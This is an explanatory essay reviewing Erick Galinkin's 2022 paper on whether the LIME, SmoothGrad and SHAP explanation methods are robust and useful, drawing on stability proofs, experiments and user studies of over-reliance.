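# Erick Galinkin on whether AI explanation methods are robust and useful

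## The 2022 paper and the three methods it reviews

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* is a short review paper by Erick Galinkin about methods that try to explain a machine learning model's individual predictions. Galinkin led the AI research team at the security company Rapid7 when he posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in March 2022. His NVIDIA author page now lists him as a research scientist working on the security of large language models. The paper compares three popular methods, LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP, using earlier studies rather than new experiments. Galinkin ends the abstract by judging that adopting them "may actually be worse than simply not using them."

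A person can directly read a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms, but not a neural network or a forest of a thousand trees. A post-hoc explanation explains such a complex model's prediction and is computed after training, without changing the model. LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP all produce a kind of post-hoc explanation called feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, an applicant's income) a number for its influence on the prediction.

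Galinkin's companion paper from the same month, *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022), distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole, from local explanations, which account for a single prediction. A bank might know that income weighs heavily across all its loan decisions and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant why they were turned down. The paper recommends that AI developers borrow routines from information security, such as threat modelling and penetration testing, partly because explanations "can be gamed to appear fair."

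### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. A simple model that imitates it there, called a surrogate model, can then serve as the explanation. For an input x, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

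where f is the complicated model and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, usually linear ones. The loss L measures how far the answers of g lie from those of f, and πₓ makes errors close to x count for more. The penalty Ω grows with the complexity of g, for example with the number of features that have a non-zero weight.

LIME perturbs an input, queries the model on each variant, weights the results and fits a linear model to them. The LIME chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* illustrates this with a spam filter and the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". LIME deletes words from the comment at random and queries the filter on each shortened version. In the versions Molnar prints, those that keep "channel!" get a spam probability of 0.99 and those without it get 0.17. LIME weights each version by the share of words it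 keeps, so a version missing one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86. A linear model fitted to these weighted results gives "channel!" a weight of about 6.2 and the other words listed in the explanation a weight of zero. For photographs, LIME switches patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("superpixels") on and off instead of deleting words.

The formula balances accuracy against simplicity, but in practice LIME minimizes only the loss, and the user sets the maximum number of features. Someone also has to choose the width of the neighbourhood. For tabular data, the Python package uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar can find no good reason for this figure, and in some cases a different width turns a positive effect into a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear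 explanation.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad comes from image classification. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would move it. Plotted as a picture, the gradient is a sensitivity map, and such maps tend to be speckled with pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply over very small distances. They moved gradually between two images that a person could not tell apart, both correctly classified, and saw the derivatives for a single pixel change significantly along the way. Their remedy was to average:

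SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [ M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ) ]

M is the ordinary sensitivity map and each ε is a new sample of Gaussian noise. The method makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues had to judge these results by eye, because there is no ground truth for which pixels mattered. They also allowed that the speckle might accurately show what the network does. A smoother map is easier to look at, but that doesn't make it more faithful, meaning that it better reflects what the model computes.

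Galinkin correctly says that SmoothGrad can be added to any gradient-based method. He also says it is meant to fix saturation, in which an important feature can have almost no gradient once the score has levelled off. Smilkov and colleagues credited other methods with addressing that problem, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the line from a reference input to the actual one. Averaging over close copies of the input is unlikely to help much, since the score will be level for most of them too.

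### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each player the average of what that player adds over every order in which the players could have joined. In SHAP the players are features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Feature i receives

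φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the payout when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is what i adds to the payout when it joins S.

Suppose a loan model predicts default with an average probability of 0.2, but predicts 0.8 for one applicant. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.6 between two features, income and time in the current job. Suppose income alone adds 0.3 to the average prediction, time in the job alone adds 0.1, and both together add 0.6. Income then adds 0.3 if it is counted first and 0.5 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Time in the job adds 0.1 if counted first and 0.3 if counted second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum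 to 0.6. Separately, the features add only 0.4, and the Shapley method splits the remaining 0.2, which comes from their combination, equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must sum to the prediction (local accuracy), and a missing feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution must not fall (consistency). This is an advantage over LIME, whose default settings can violate local accuracy and consistency. But the theorem is about dividing credit, and it doesn't establish whether the resulting numbers are useful to the person reading them.

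Shapley values are hard to compute exactly for two reasons. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so thirty features form more than a billion. Most models also cannot accept an input with missing features, so v(S) has to be the model's expected output given the known features, which must be estimated from data. Lundberg and Lee simplified the estimate by treating features as independent and, optionally, the model as linear. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression. It is in effect LIME with weights chosen so that the solution recovers the Shapley values. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five.

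Galinkin writes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. The difficulty depends on the type of model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) establishes hardness results for a range of neural networks and for tree ensembles such as random forests. But for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

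### The comparison table

Galinkin sets the methods side by side on four properties:

| Method | Methodology | Local explanation | Visualizable | Model agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Perturbation | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | Yes | Yes | No |
| SHAP | Perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they work on any model, while SmoothGrad needs gradients. All three methods have the same entry in the "local" column.

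Galinkin doubts that the methodological distinction means much. He relies on a proof by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, give the same explanation in expectation if both use the same Gaussian noise. The proof is narrower than his conclusion. C-LIME handles only continuous features and omits LIME's distance weights and complexity penalty, and the theorem does not cover SHAP.

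The hardest entry to defend is the "No" for LIME under "Visualizable". Galinkin writes that LIME "does not lend itself to a natural visualization," but several of the studies he cites display its output visually. Ribeiro and colleagues highlighted words in newsgroup posts, and they explained a photograph that a network had labelled "electric guitar" by showing the patches that counted towards the label, including the fretboard, and greying out the rest. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed participants LIME's output as coloured highlights in beer and book reviews. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, drew it as regions on images of handwritten digits.

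Galinkin's reason is that such a picture would describe the surrogate model, not the larger model behind it. This is a fair warning about faithfulness, but Kernel SHAP also fits a linear surrogate, and he marks SHAP as visualizable. He adds that SHAP does not produce heat maps on images, although Lundberg and Lee printed digits with red areas that raised the probability of a class and blue areas that lowered it. Wright (2022), who summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, repeated the claim about LIME without comment. The mistake has little effect on the larger argument, which does not use that column.

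### The argument and the verdict

Galinkin criticizes the three methods in a later part of the paper, on weaknesses. He argues that explanations are unstable, citing Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found that a slight change to an input can alter the explanation considerably while barely changing the prediction. Explanations can also be manipulated to make an unfair model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. And people defer to them. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A common safeguard for automated decisions is a "human in the loop", a person who sees the system's recommendation and has the final say. Galinkin concludes that if this person receives unreliable explanations and tends to believe them, the safeguard is "nothing more than a security blanket."

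The paper makes two arguments, one about inattentive users and one about unreliable explanations, and either could hold without the other. Deference alone would undermine the safeguard, even if the explanations were stable and free of manipulation, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation checks nothing. Instability and manipulation matter most for readers who study each explanation carefully, such as auditors, because they could still be misled.

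Galinkin also covers less than he announces in the abstract, which lists three criteria: robustness, "in the sense of sample complexity and stability"; understandability, meaning that explanations agree with what users expect; and usability, meaning that someone can use an explanation to modify the model. The table has no column for any of them. He discusses stability properly but doesn't discuss sample complexity, the number of perturbed samples a method needs before its output settles, even though he cites other results from the paper in which Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds for it.

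For understandability, Galinkin offers evidence about trust and deference, which is a different subject. Lundberg and Lee tested it more directly by asking people to assign credit in two small made-up problems, and found that SHAP matched their answers much better than the alternatives did. Usability has the least evidence of the three. The closest is *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), by Arora and colleagues, but its participants rewrote hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence, which changed the input and not the model. Galinkin leaves out an experiment that fits his own definition, in which Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers with no machine learning background improve a text classifier by removing irrelevant words that LIME had revealed.

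Galinkin calls the methods "insufficient" and says they "may" be worse than nothing. Showing that the methods have serious faults is enough to support the first claim. The second requires comparing decisions made with explanations against the same decisions made without them, and Galinkin never sets out that comparison.

The stronger claim is absent from the conclusion, where Galinkin writes that post-hoc methods "offer significant opportunity" to make machine learning more usable and comprehensible, and that their problems "may not be unsolvable or inherent." He asks for more foundational work and suggests counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the outcome to be different, as a possible way forward. He also lists "a lack of theoretical guarantees" among the remaining faults, which is too sweeping because Agarwal and colleagues had proved a form of robustness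 for SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The conclusion is closer to a request for better tools, though someone who read only the abstract could reasonably stop using the existing ones.

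## Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. For example, two people with almost identical records and the same score from a loan model would expect to hear the same reasons. Galinkin argues that explanation methods lack stability, relying mainly on three studies. One is an experiment that supports him, although it left out SmoothGrad. Another is a mathematical proof that is mostly evidence against his claim. The third, a study of LIME under "data shift", measured something different from what he reports.

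### A measure of instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put a number on instability, which they called the local Lipschitz estimate. For an input x it is

L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of [ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ ]

where E(x) is the explanation for x, written as a list of feature scores, and the double bars stand for distance. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a neighbourhood of radius ε. If the worst neighbour lies 0.05 away and its explanation differs by 0.5, the estimate is 10.

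It is impossible to try every neighbour, so they used an optimizer that picks each new candidate based on earlier ones. They set the radius to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst neighbour, so if anything, this should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

They first tested only LIME and SHAP, on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, and found pairs of very close inputs with considerably different explanations. They then compared seven methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Small changes to the digits affected all seven methods, and LIME the most, which they attributed to LIME scoring a few whole patches of the image. Perturbation methods were less stable overall than gradient methods. The researchers had searched for worst-case neighbours,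 but adding random noise to a digit also changed the explanations considerably.

For photographs, the search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few images. In one, a network recognized a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The altered copy looked the same and got 0.7307, yet its explanation was markedly different. That explanation was a plain gradient map, so gradient methods can also give different explanations for similar inputs. SmoothGrad was designed to steady such maps, but it was not among the seven methods.

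The estimate has no natural scale, and it tends to be larger for methods that produce larger numbers. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score from 0 to 1 so that people could compare methods and datasets.

### The proof for SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Agarwal and colleagues approached stability mathematically. Their proof that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, meaning on average over unlimited samples, rests on a formula that the two methods share. If both draw samples a from a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation σ, each gives feature i the score

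cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

C-LIME fits a straight line by least squares, so its slope is a covariance divided by a variance. SmoothGrad averages gradients, and by Stein's lemma that average equals the same ratio when the noise is normally distributed.

They then proved that both methods are stable. The distance between two explanations is at most L times the distance between the inputs, with

L = (maximum gradient) / (2σ)

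If a model's gradient never exceeds 2, the constant is 1 when σ = 1, so two inputs 0.1 apart have explanations at most 0.1 apart. When σ = 0.1, the constant is 10, and the explanations can be as much as 1 apart.

The published constant is too small because the proof drops a factor of two when it bounds the difference between two averages. For example, f(x) = 2|x| has slope −2 to the left of zero and 2 to the right. With σ = 1, its SmoothGrad scores at −0.05 and 0.05 are about −0.08 and 0.08. The gap of 0.16 exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.1. Restoring the factor gives L = (maximum gradient)/σ, which doubles the limits in the example to 0.2 and 2. The guarantee holds with this larger constant, and it still weakens in proportion as σ shrinks.

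Galinkin summarizes this work as finding that robustness is "sensitive to variance in the data," but σ is the spread of the noise that the method adds. Users cannot choose how variable the data are, but they can raise σ to get steadier explanations. However, a larger σ averages the model's behaviour over a wider region, so the explanation describes the individual case less closely.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on small neural networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations with as few as 100 perturbations, far fewer than the theory required. Smaller values of σ made them converge faster, both to each other and to stable explanations. The theorem can still hold, because it covers the worst possible model with a given maximum gradient. A small trained network is probably close to linear within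 a narrow neighbourhood, in which case a few samples are enough.

### Why LIME is less stable in use

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, but perturbation methods did worse in the experiments, partly because real explanations use a limited number of samples. Each SmoothGrad sample gives a slope for every feature, whereas each C-LIME sample gives a single output, and the regression has to estimate all the slopes from these outputs. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derived, the number of samples C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of that number. In their experiments, SmoothGrad also settled sooner and came closer to perfect stability.

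The proof also doesn't cover LIME as people usually run it. By default LIME sorts continuous values into bins before it fits the surrogate model, and it often keeps only a few features. A tiny change in an input can push a value into another bin or drop a feature. Most of the gradient methods that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested, by contrast, involve no random sampling. The theorem and their experiment can both be right because they compare different pairs of methods.

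LIME also draws new samples every time it runs. Vascotto and colleagues point out that two runs on the same input can therefore produce scores that differ in size or even in sign. Some of the instability in the 2018 experiment may have come from this resampling rather than from changes to the input.

More recent studies have measured that noise by repeating the explanation of a single input. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports poor stability for LIME and more consistent results for SHAP. LIME's stability depended heavily on the type of classifier and tended to fall as the recorded sequences of events got longer. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports better stability for LIME on images. It ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.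 The study kept the division into patches fixed, which removed one possible source of variation.

A repeatable explanation could still change when the input changes slightly. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, measured this using ordinary small changes rather than worst-case ones. They created neighbours by moving each case slightly towards a similar real case, kept only those with the same predicted class, and averaged the correlation between the original case's feature ranking and its neighbours' rankings. The least stable method they scored, on average, was one they had designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by the most similar known cases. They did not score LIME or SHAP, but note that earlier work had shown both to be unstable and that people still use them widely, even in high-risk applications.

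SHAP is also sensitive to how people prepare the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which grouping ages into bands changed the importance SHAP assigned to features. Galinkin's complaint is still well founded for LIME and, to a lesser degree, for SHAP. He has little evidence of this kind against SmoothGrad.

### LIME and data shift

Galinkin also writes that LIME "is not robust to changes in the distribution of the data," and adds that such changes are common once a model is in use. A fraud detector, for instance, may face new kinds of fraud a year after training. He cites Rahnama and Boström (2019), *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, but they studied whether the artificial samples that LIME creates resemble the model's training data. They did not test what happens when the data change after training.

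Rahnama and Boström found that LIME's samples did not resemble the training data. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared LIME's shortened versions with the most similar training posts. With 20 or more of each, the two groups differed significantly for every post. The classifier's outputs for the two groups also differed in 72% of cases with 20 samples, and in nearly all cases with 100. The researchers found the same problem in all 188 photographs for which they report results.

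A post with random words missing is bound to look different from a real one, and with enough samples a statistical test will detect even a harmless difference. The surrogate models' poor match to the classifier's scores is more worrying. The researchers judged the match to be not much better than random on the newsgroup posts, and it was worse on the photographs. A larger shift went with a poorer match only in some cases, so the shift may not fully explain the poor match.

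This is evidence about faithfulness, and in one respect it is more serious than Galinkin's version. The mismatch arises even if the incoming data never change, because LIME learns about the model from inputs that the model was never trained to handle. (Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit the same gap.)

### Whether an unstable model should have stable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised an objection to their own standard. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on background noise, using different specks in different images. An explanation that includes the specks will be accurate but unstable. They concluded that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging the model may want to see the specks. Someone trying to understand what the model has learned about the world needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, and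 perhaps more stable.

A model's gradient can also change sharply while its output barely changes. The function 0.001·sin(1000x) never varies by more than 0.002, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003. An accurate gradient map of such a model would change abruptly. Something similar may have happened with the bull mastiff, whose probability hardly changed.

The stability of SHAP, which does not use gradients in this way, depends more directly on the model's output. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, SHAP explanations change by at most 2√d·L per unit, where d is the number of features. With 16 features and L = 1, the limit is 8. The proof covers exact SHAP values with missing features set to zero,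 so sampling error can add to the change. Training networks to be smoother also made their explanations more stable. Some of the instability that critics attribute to SHAP may therefore come from the model.

Newer measures are designed to separate the two. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes one called relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output instead of the change in the input. It therefore doesn't penalize an explanation that changes because the prediction changed. It would probably still penalize the bull mastiff explanation, even if the gradient map was accurate.

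Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, accepts the exception for debugging only when the engineer is checking that the model's mathematics works as expected. Improving the model requires knowing which patterns are real, and an explanation that disappears after a tiny change is poor evidence of a real pattern. Hancox-Li adds that all measurements have limited precision. If rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred changes the reasons for a rejection, the bank has little basis for offering either set of reasons, even if each accurately describes the model at the exact input it was generated for.

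### Stability without faithfulness

A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable, with a local Lipschitz estimate of zero, but its explanations would be worthless. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) therefore also require that clearly different cases should usually receive different explanations. They cite an experiment in which many saliency maps (pictures of the pixels that supposedly mattered) looked strikingly similar for trained and untrained networks of the same design, so those maps can't have shown much about what the trained networks had learned.

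Schuster and Boge treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for trust. They also want different methods to agree with one another, but they concede that consistency does not ensure correctness. The true explanation is usually unknown, so several methods could agree and all be wrong.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a sharper result about what a user can learn from explanation methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

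If a model's only feature is income, the SHAP value of income is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models both give an applicant a 0.5 chance of approval, and both average 0.3 over the training data. Income then has a SHAP value of 0.2 in both models. But near this applicant's income, one model's prediction may rise with income while the other's falls, provided that differences elsewhere keep the averages equal. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the SHAP value whether earning more would help.

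Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any input and any SHAP value if the family of models is flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. A rule for telling rising models from falling ones can be scored by adding the shares of each kind that it correctly identifies in the worst case. Tossing a coin scores 1, and no rule based only on a complete and linear explanation can guarantee a higher score.

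The theorem still holds if the models' steepness is limited, which is the condition under which SHAP is provably stable. So even when SHAP values are stable, the user may still have to guess the direction of an effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, because a worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train. They tried to infer from the explanations whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data. However, the version of LIME they tested used normally distributed noise and so resembled C-LIME. On images, every method was close to random.

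A SHAP value correctly divides up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, so these results count less against SHAP's arithmetic than against the common practice of reading its values as forecasts of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, though a value of zero does not generally imply that.

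Requiring explanations to be more stable can make them less useful. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose explanations change continuously with the input can fail to give correct advice near a model's decision boundary. The right advice reverses abruptly at some points there, which a continuous explanation cannot do.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change the output by more than 1%. For a model of limited steepness, about 20,000 queries would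 detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

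## Whether explanations help the people who see them

An explanation could be stable and faithful and still be useless to the person reading it. Galinkin argues that explanations can do harm by encouraging over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong recommendations. Two of the experiments he cites are detailed enough to test this claim. In the first, people used a model's advice to answer questions. In the second, people tried to rewrite a text so that a model would classify it differently.

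### Advice on reviews and exam questions

Many researchers had reported that people make more accurate decisions when a model explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these experiments the model was more accurate than the people it advised, even after they had seen its advice. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, for example, participants were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their scores, whether or not they understand it any better. (Galinkin cites the same study as evidence that people with algorithmic help often do worse than both the algorithm and people without help. Only the first half of that fits these figures.)

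Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, analysed about 100 in each condition. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either the words that LIME highlighted as influential or a passage that one of the researchers had picked as convincing. For the exam questions, it was a short written argument.

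The results for beer reviews were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.84 |
| People alone | 0.82 |
| People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence | 0.89 |
| People also shown a LIME explanation | 0.88 |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but showing people an explanation along with the confidence score did not significantly improve their decisions. The difference on this task was between 0.89 and 0.88 (p = .24), and the differences on the other two tasks were not significant either. Poor explanations from LIME are probably not the reason, because passages picked by a researcher also did not lead to significantly better decisions.

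Explanations tended to help people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 reviews. Without explanations, people judge 79 of those 84 correctly and catch 10 of the model's 16 mistakes, for a total of 89 correct. With explanations, they agree with the model more often, so they judge 82 of the 84 correctly but catch only 7 of the mistakes. The total is still 89, but the share of mistakes they miss rises from 38% to 56%, which matters a great deal if their job is to catch mistakes.

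Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, participants who saw an explanation of its recommendation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the model because most of its mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot. One participant reported ignoring the model's advice after it led to two wrong answers.

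The researchers also tried to reduce over-reliance by highlighting the evidence for both answers, instead of only the recommended one, when the model's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This is less surprising given that the model was still right on 18 of the 25 lowest-confidence reviews in each set, so disagreeing at random would have lost more correct answers than it gained. To benefit, participants had to identify the seven wrong recommendations, and the highlighting may not have helped them do that.

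The study formally measured only accuracy. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Reading faster is a benefit, but someone who stops at a highlighted opening sentence can miss a complaint at the end.

### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

Galinkin writes that for some users an explanation increases trust "even when the explanations are incorrect," and cites Bansal and colleagues. Their experiment compared right and wrong recommendations, and did not test whether people can recognize a false explanation. An explanation of a wrong recommendation can be accurate. If a classifier calls a hostile review positive because of the word "wonderful", highlighting "wonderful" correctly shows what caused the error. Bansal and colleagues also mention earlier psychological research in which people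 were persuaded by other people's wrong explanations, and Galinkin's wording may come from there.

Galinkin cites *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) for the claim that people also believe "completely random" explanations. Participants wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the screen supposedly measured how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction. The median participant rated its accuracy 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and some made excuses for it, including one who wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with."

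The gauge's random reading was a prediction, not an explanation of one. Springer and colleagues had no comparison group and only 12 participants, four of whom mainly helped them fix problems with the design. They concluded that people rely on a system's apparent authority when they have no explanation, and recommended short explanations with access to further detail. The pilot is some evidence of deference to algorithms, but it doesn't support the claim about explanations.

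Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *Interpreting Interpretability*, which Galinkin cites for a different point, that data scientists misuse explanation tools. Their results partly support the stronger claim. They surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some saw genuine charts of which features mattered. Others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The second group had less confidence in the model, which is how people should react to a nonsensical explanation. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use.

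Kaur and colleagues had first watched 11 data scientists explore the same model, using data in which the researchers had planted six common problems. In one, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about the jump. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

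Five of the 11 participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and is simple enough to read without a post-hoc explanation. Participants over-trusted both, so misplaced trust is not limited to post-hoc methods. In the survey, though, those with the additive model read its charts more accurately. Everyone had one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found more problems without either.

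### Rewriting hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, by Arora and colleagues, tested whether explanations teach people something about a model that they can use later. Its 173 participants worked with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was BERT, a neural network that was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed how the classifier had labelled a review, then had three minutes to edit it to lower the classifier's confidence and, if possible, flip the label. They could not change what the review said about the stay, and they saw the classifier's confidence update as they typed.

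Each person edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. Explanations appeared only in training. For BERT, the participants flipped these shares of the labels:

| Explanation shown in training | Flipped in training | Flipped in test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Coefficients of a linear surrogate | 32.2% | 21.3% |
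| The same coefficients plus cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

The researchers had trained the linear surrogate on BERT's answers to about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. The cue words were the 20 words that the surrogate associated most strongly with each label.

With about 25 people in each group, the difference between LIME's 7.7% and the better result with no explanation could easily be due to chance. Galinkin reports that the linear surrogate made participants significantly better at changing the label, but in the test phase this was true only when they had also seen the cue words. The gain from the coefficients alone fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

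The linear surrogate is also a post-hoc explanation, but it is global rather than local because it covers hotel reviews in general. The experiment is therefore evidence against two local methods and fairly strong evidence for a global one. Galinkin describes the result correctly but lists it among the weaknesses of explanation methods, so a reader could easily miss that a post-hoc explanation produced the best result.

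The test also suited global explanations, because a list of words that BERT associates with fake reviews applies to the next review, while an explanation of one review may not. Someone deciding on a loan or a diagnosis would normally have the explanation in front of them, as participants did in training. When participants could see the explanations, integrated gradients significantly raised the share of flipped labels, from 15.0% to 23.6%.

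A second classifier in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* suggests that forgetting, or failing to generalize, was part of the problem. It was a linear model, so the researchers could give participants an exact explanation by showing them its coefficients. Seeing the coefficients raised the share of flipped labels in training from 8.2% to 36.7%. In the test phase, when the coefficients were no longer shown, the share was 16.0% for participants who had seen them and 15.0% for those who had not, although those who had seen them did lower the classifier's confidence slightly more.

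LIME also did poorly in training, even though participants seem to have paid attention to its highlights. In 67.2% of cases, the first word they replaced in a review was among the fifth of words that LIME had highlighted most strongly. But these words often had little influence, and editing them lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear surrogate.

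No explanation helped people guess how either classifier would label a review. People in every group were right between 53% and 61% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Knowing a few words that push a classifier toward one label is evidently much easier than knowing how all the words in a review combine to determine its label.

### Evidence from medicine

Doctors might use explanations better than crowd workers, who have little reason to scrutinize a beer review. Galinkin cites *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), which argues that a heat map of a medical image can mark a region without showing what in that region influenced the model. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over part of a lung can't tell from it whether the model responded to a nodule or to some flaw in the image. The argument appeared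 in a journal's opinion section, and it would take trials to show how much this ambiguity matters in practice.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one such trial, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice may explain some of it, since the map always came last. Much as with the beer reviews, the prediction helped and the explanation made little difference.

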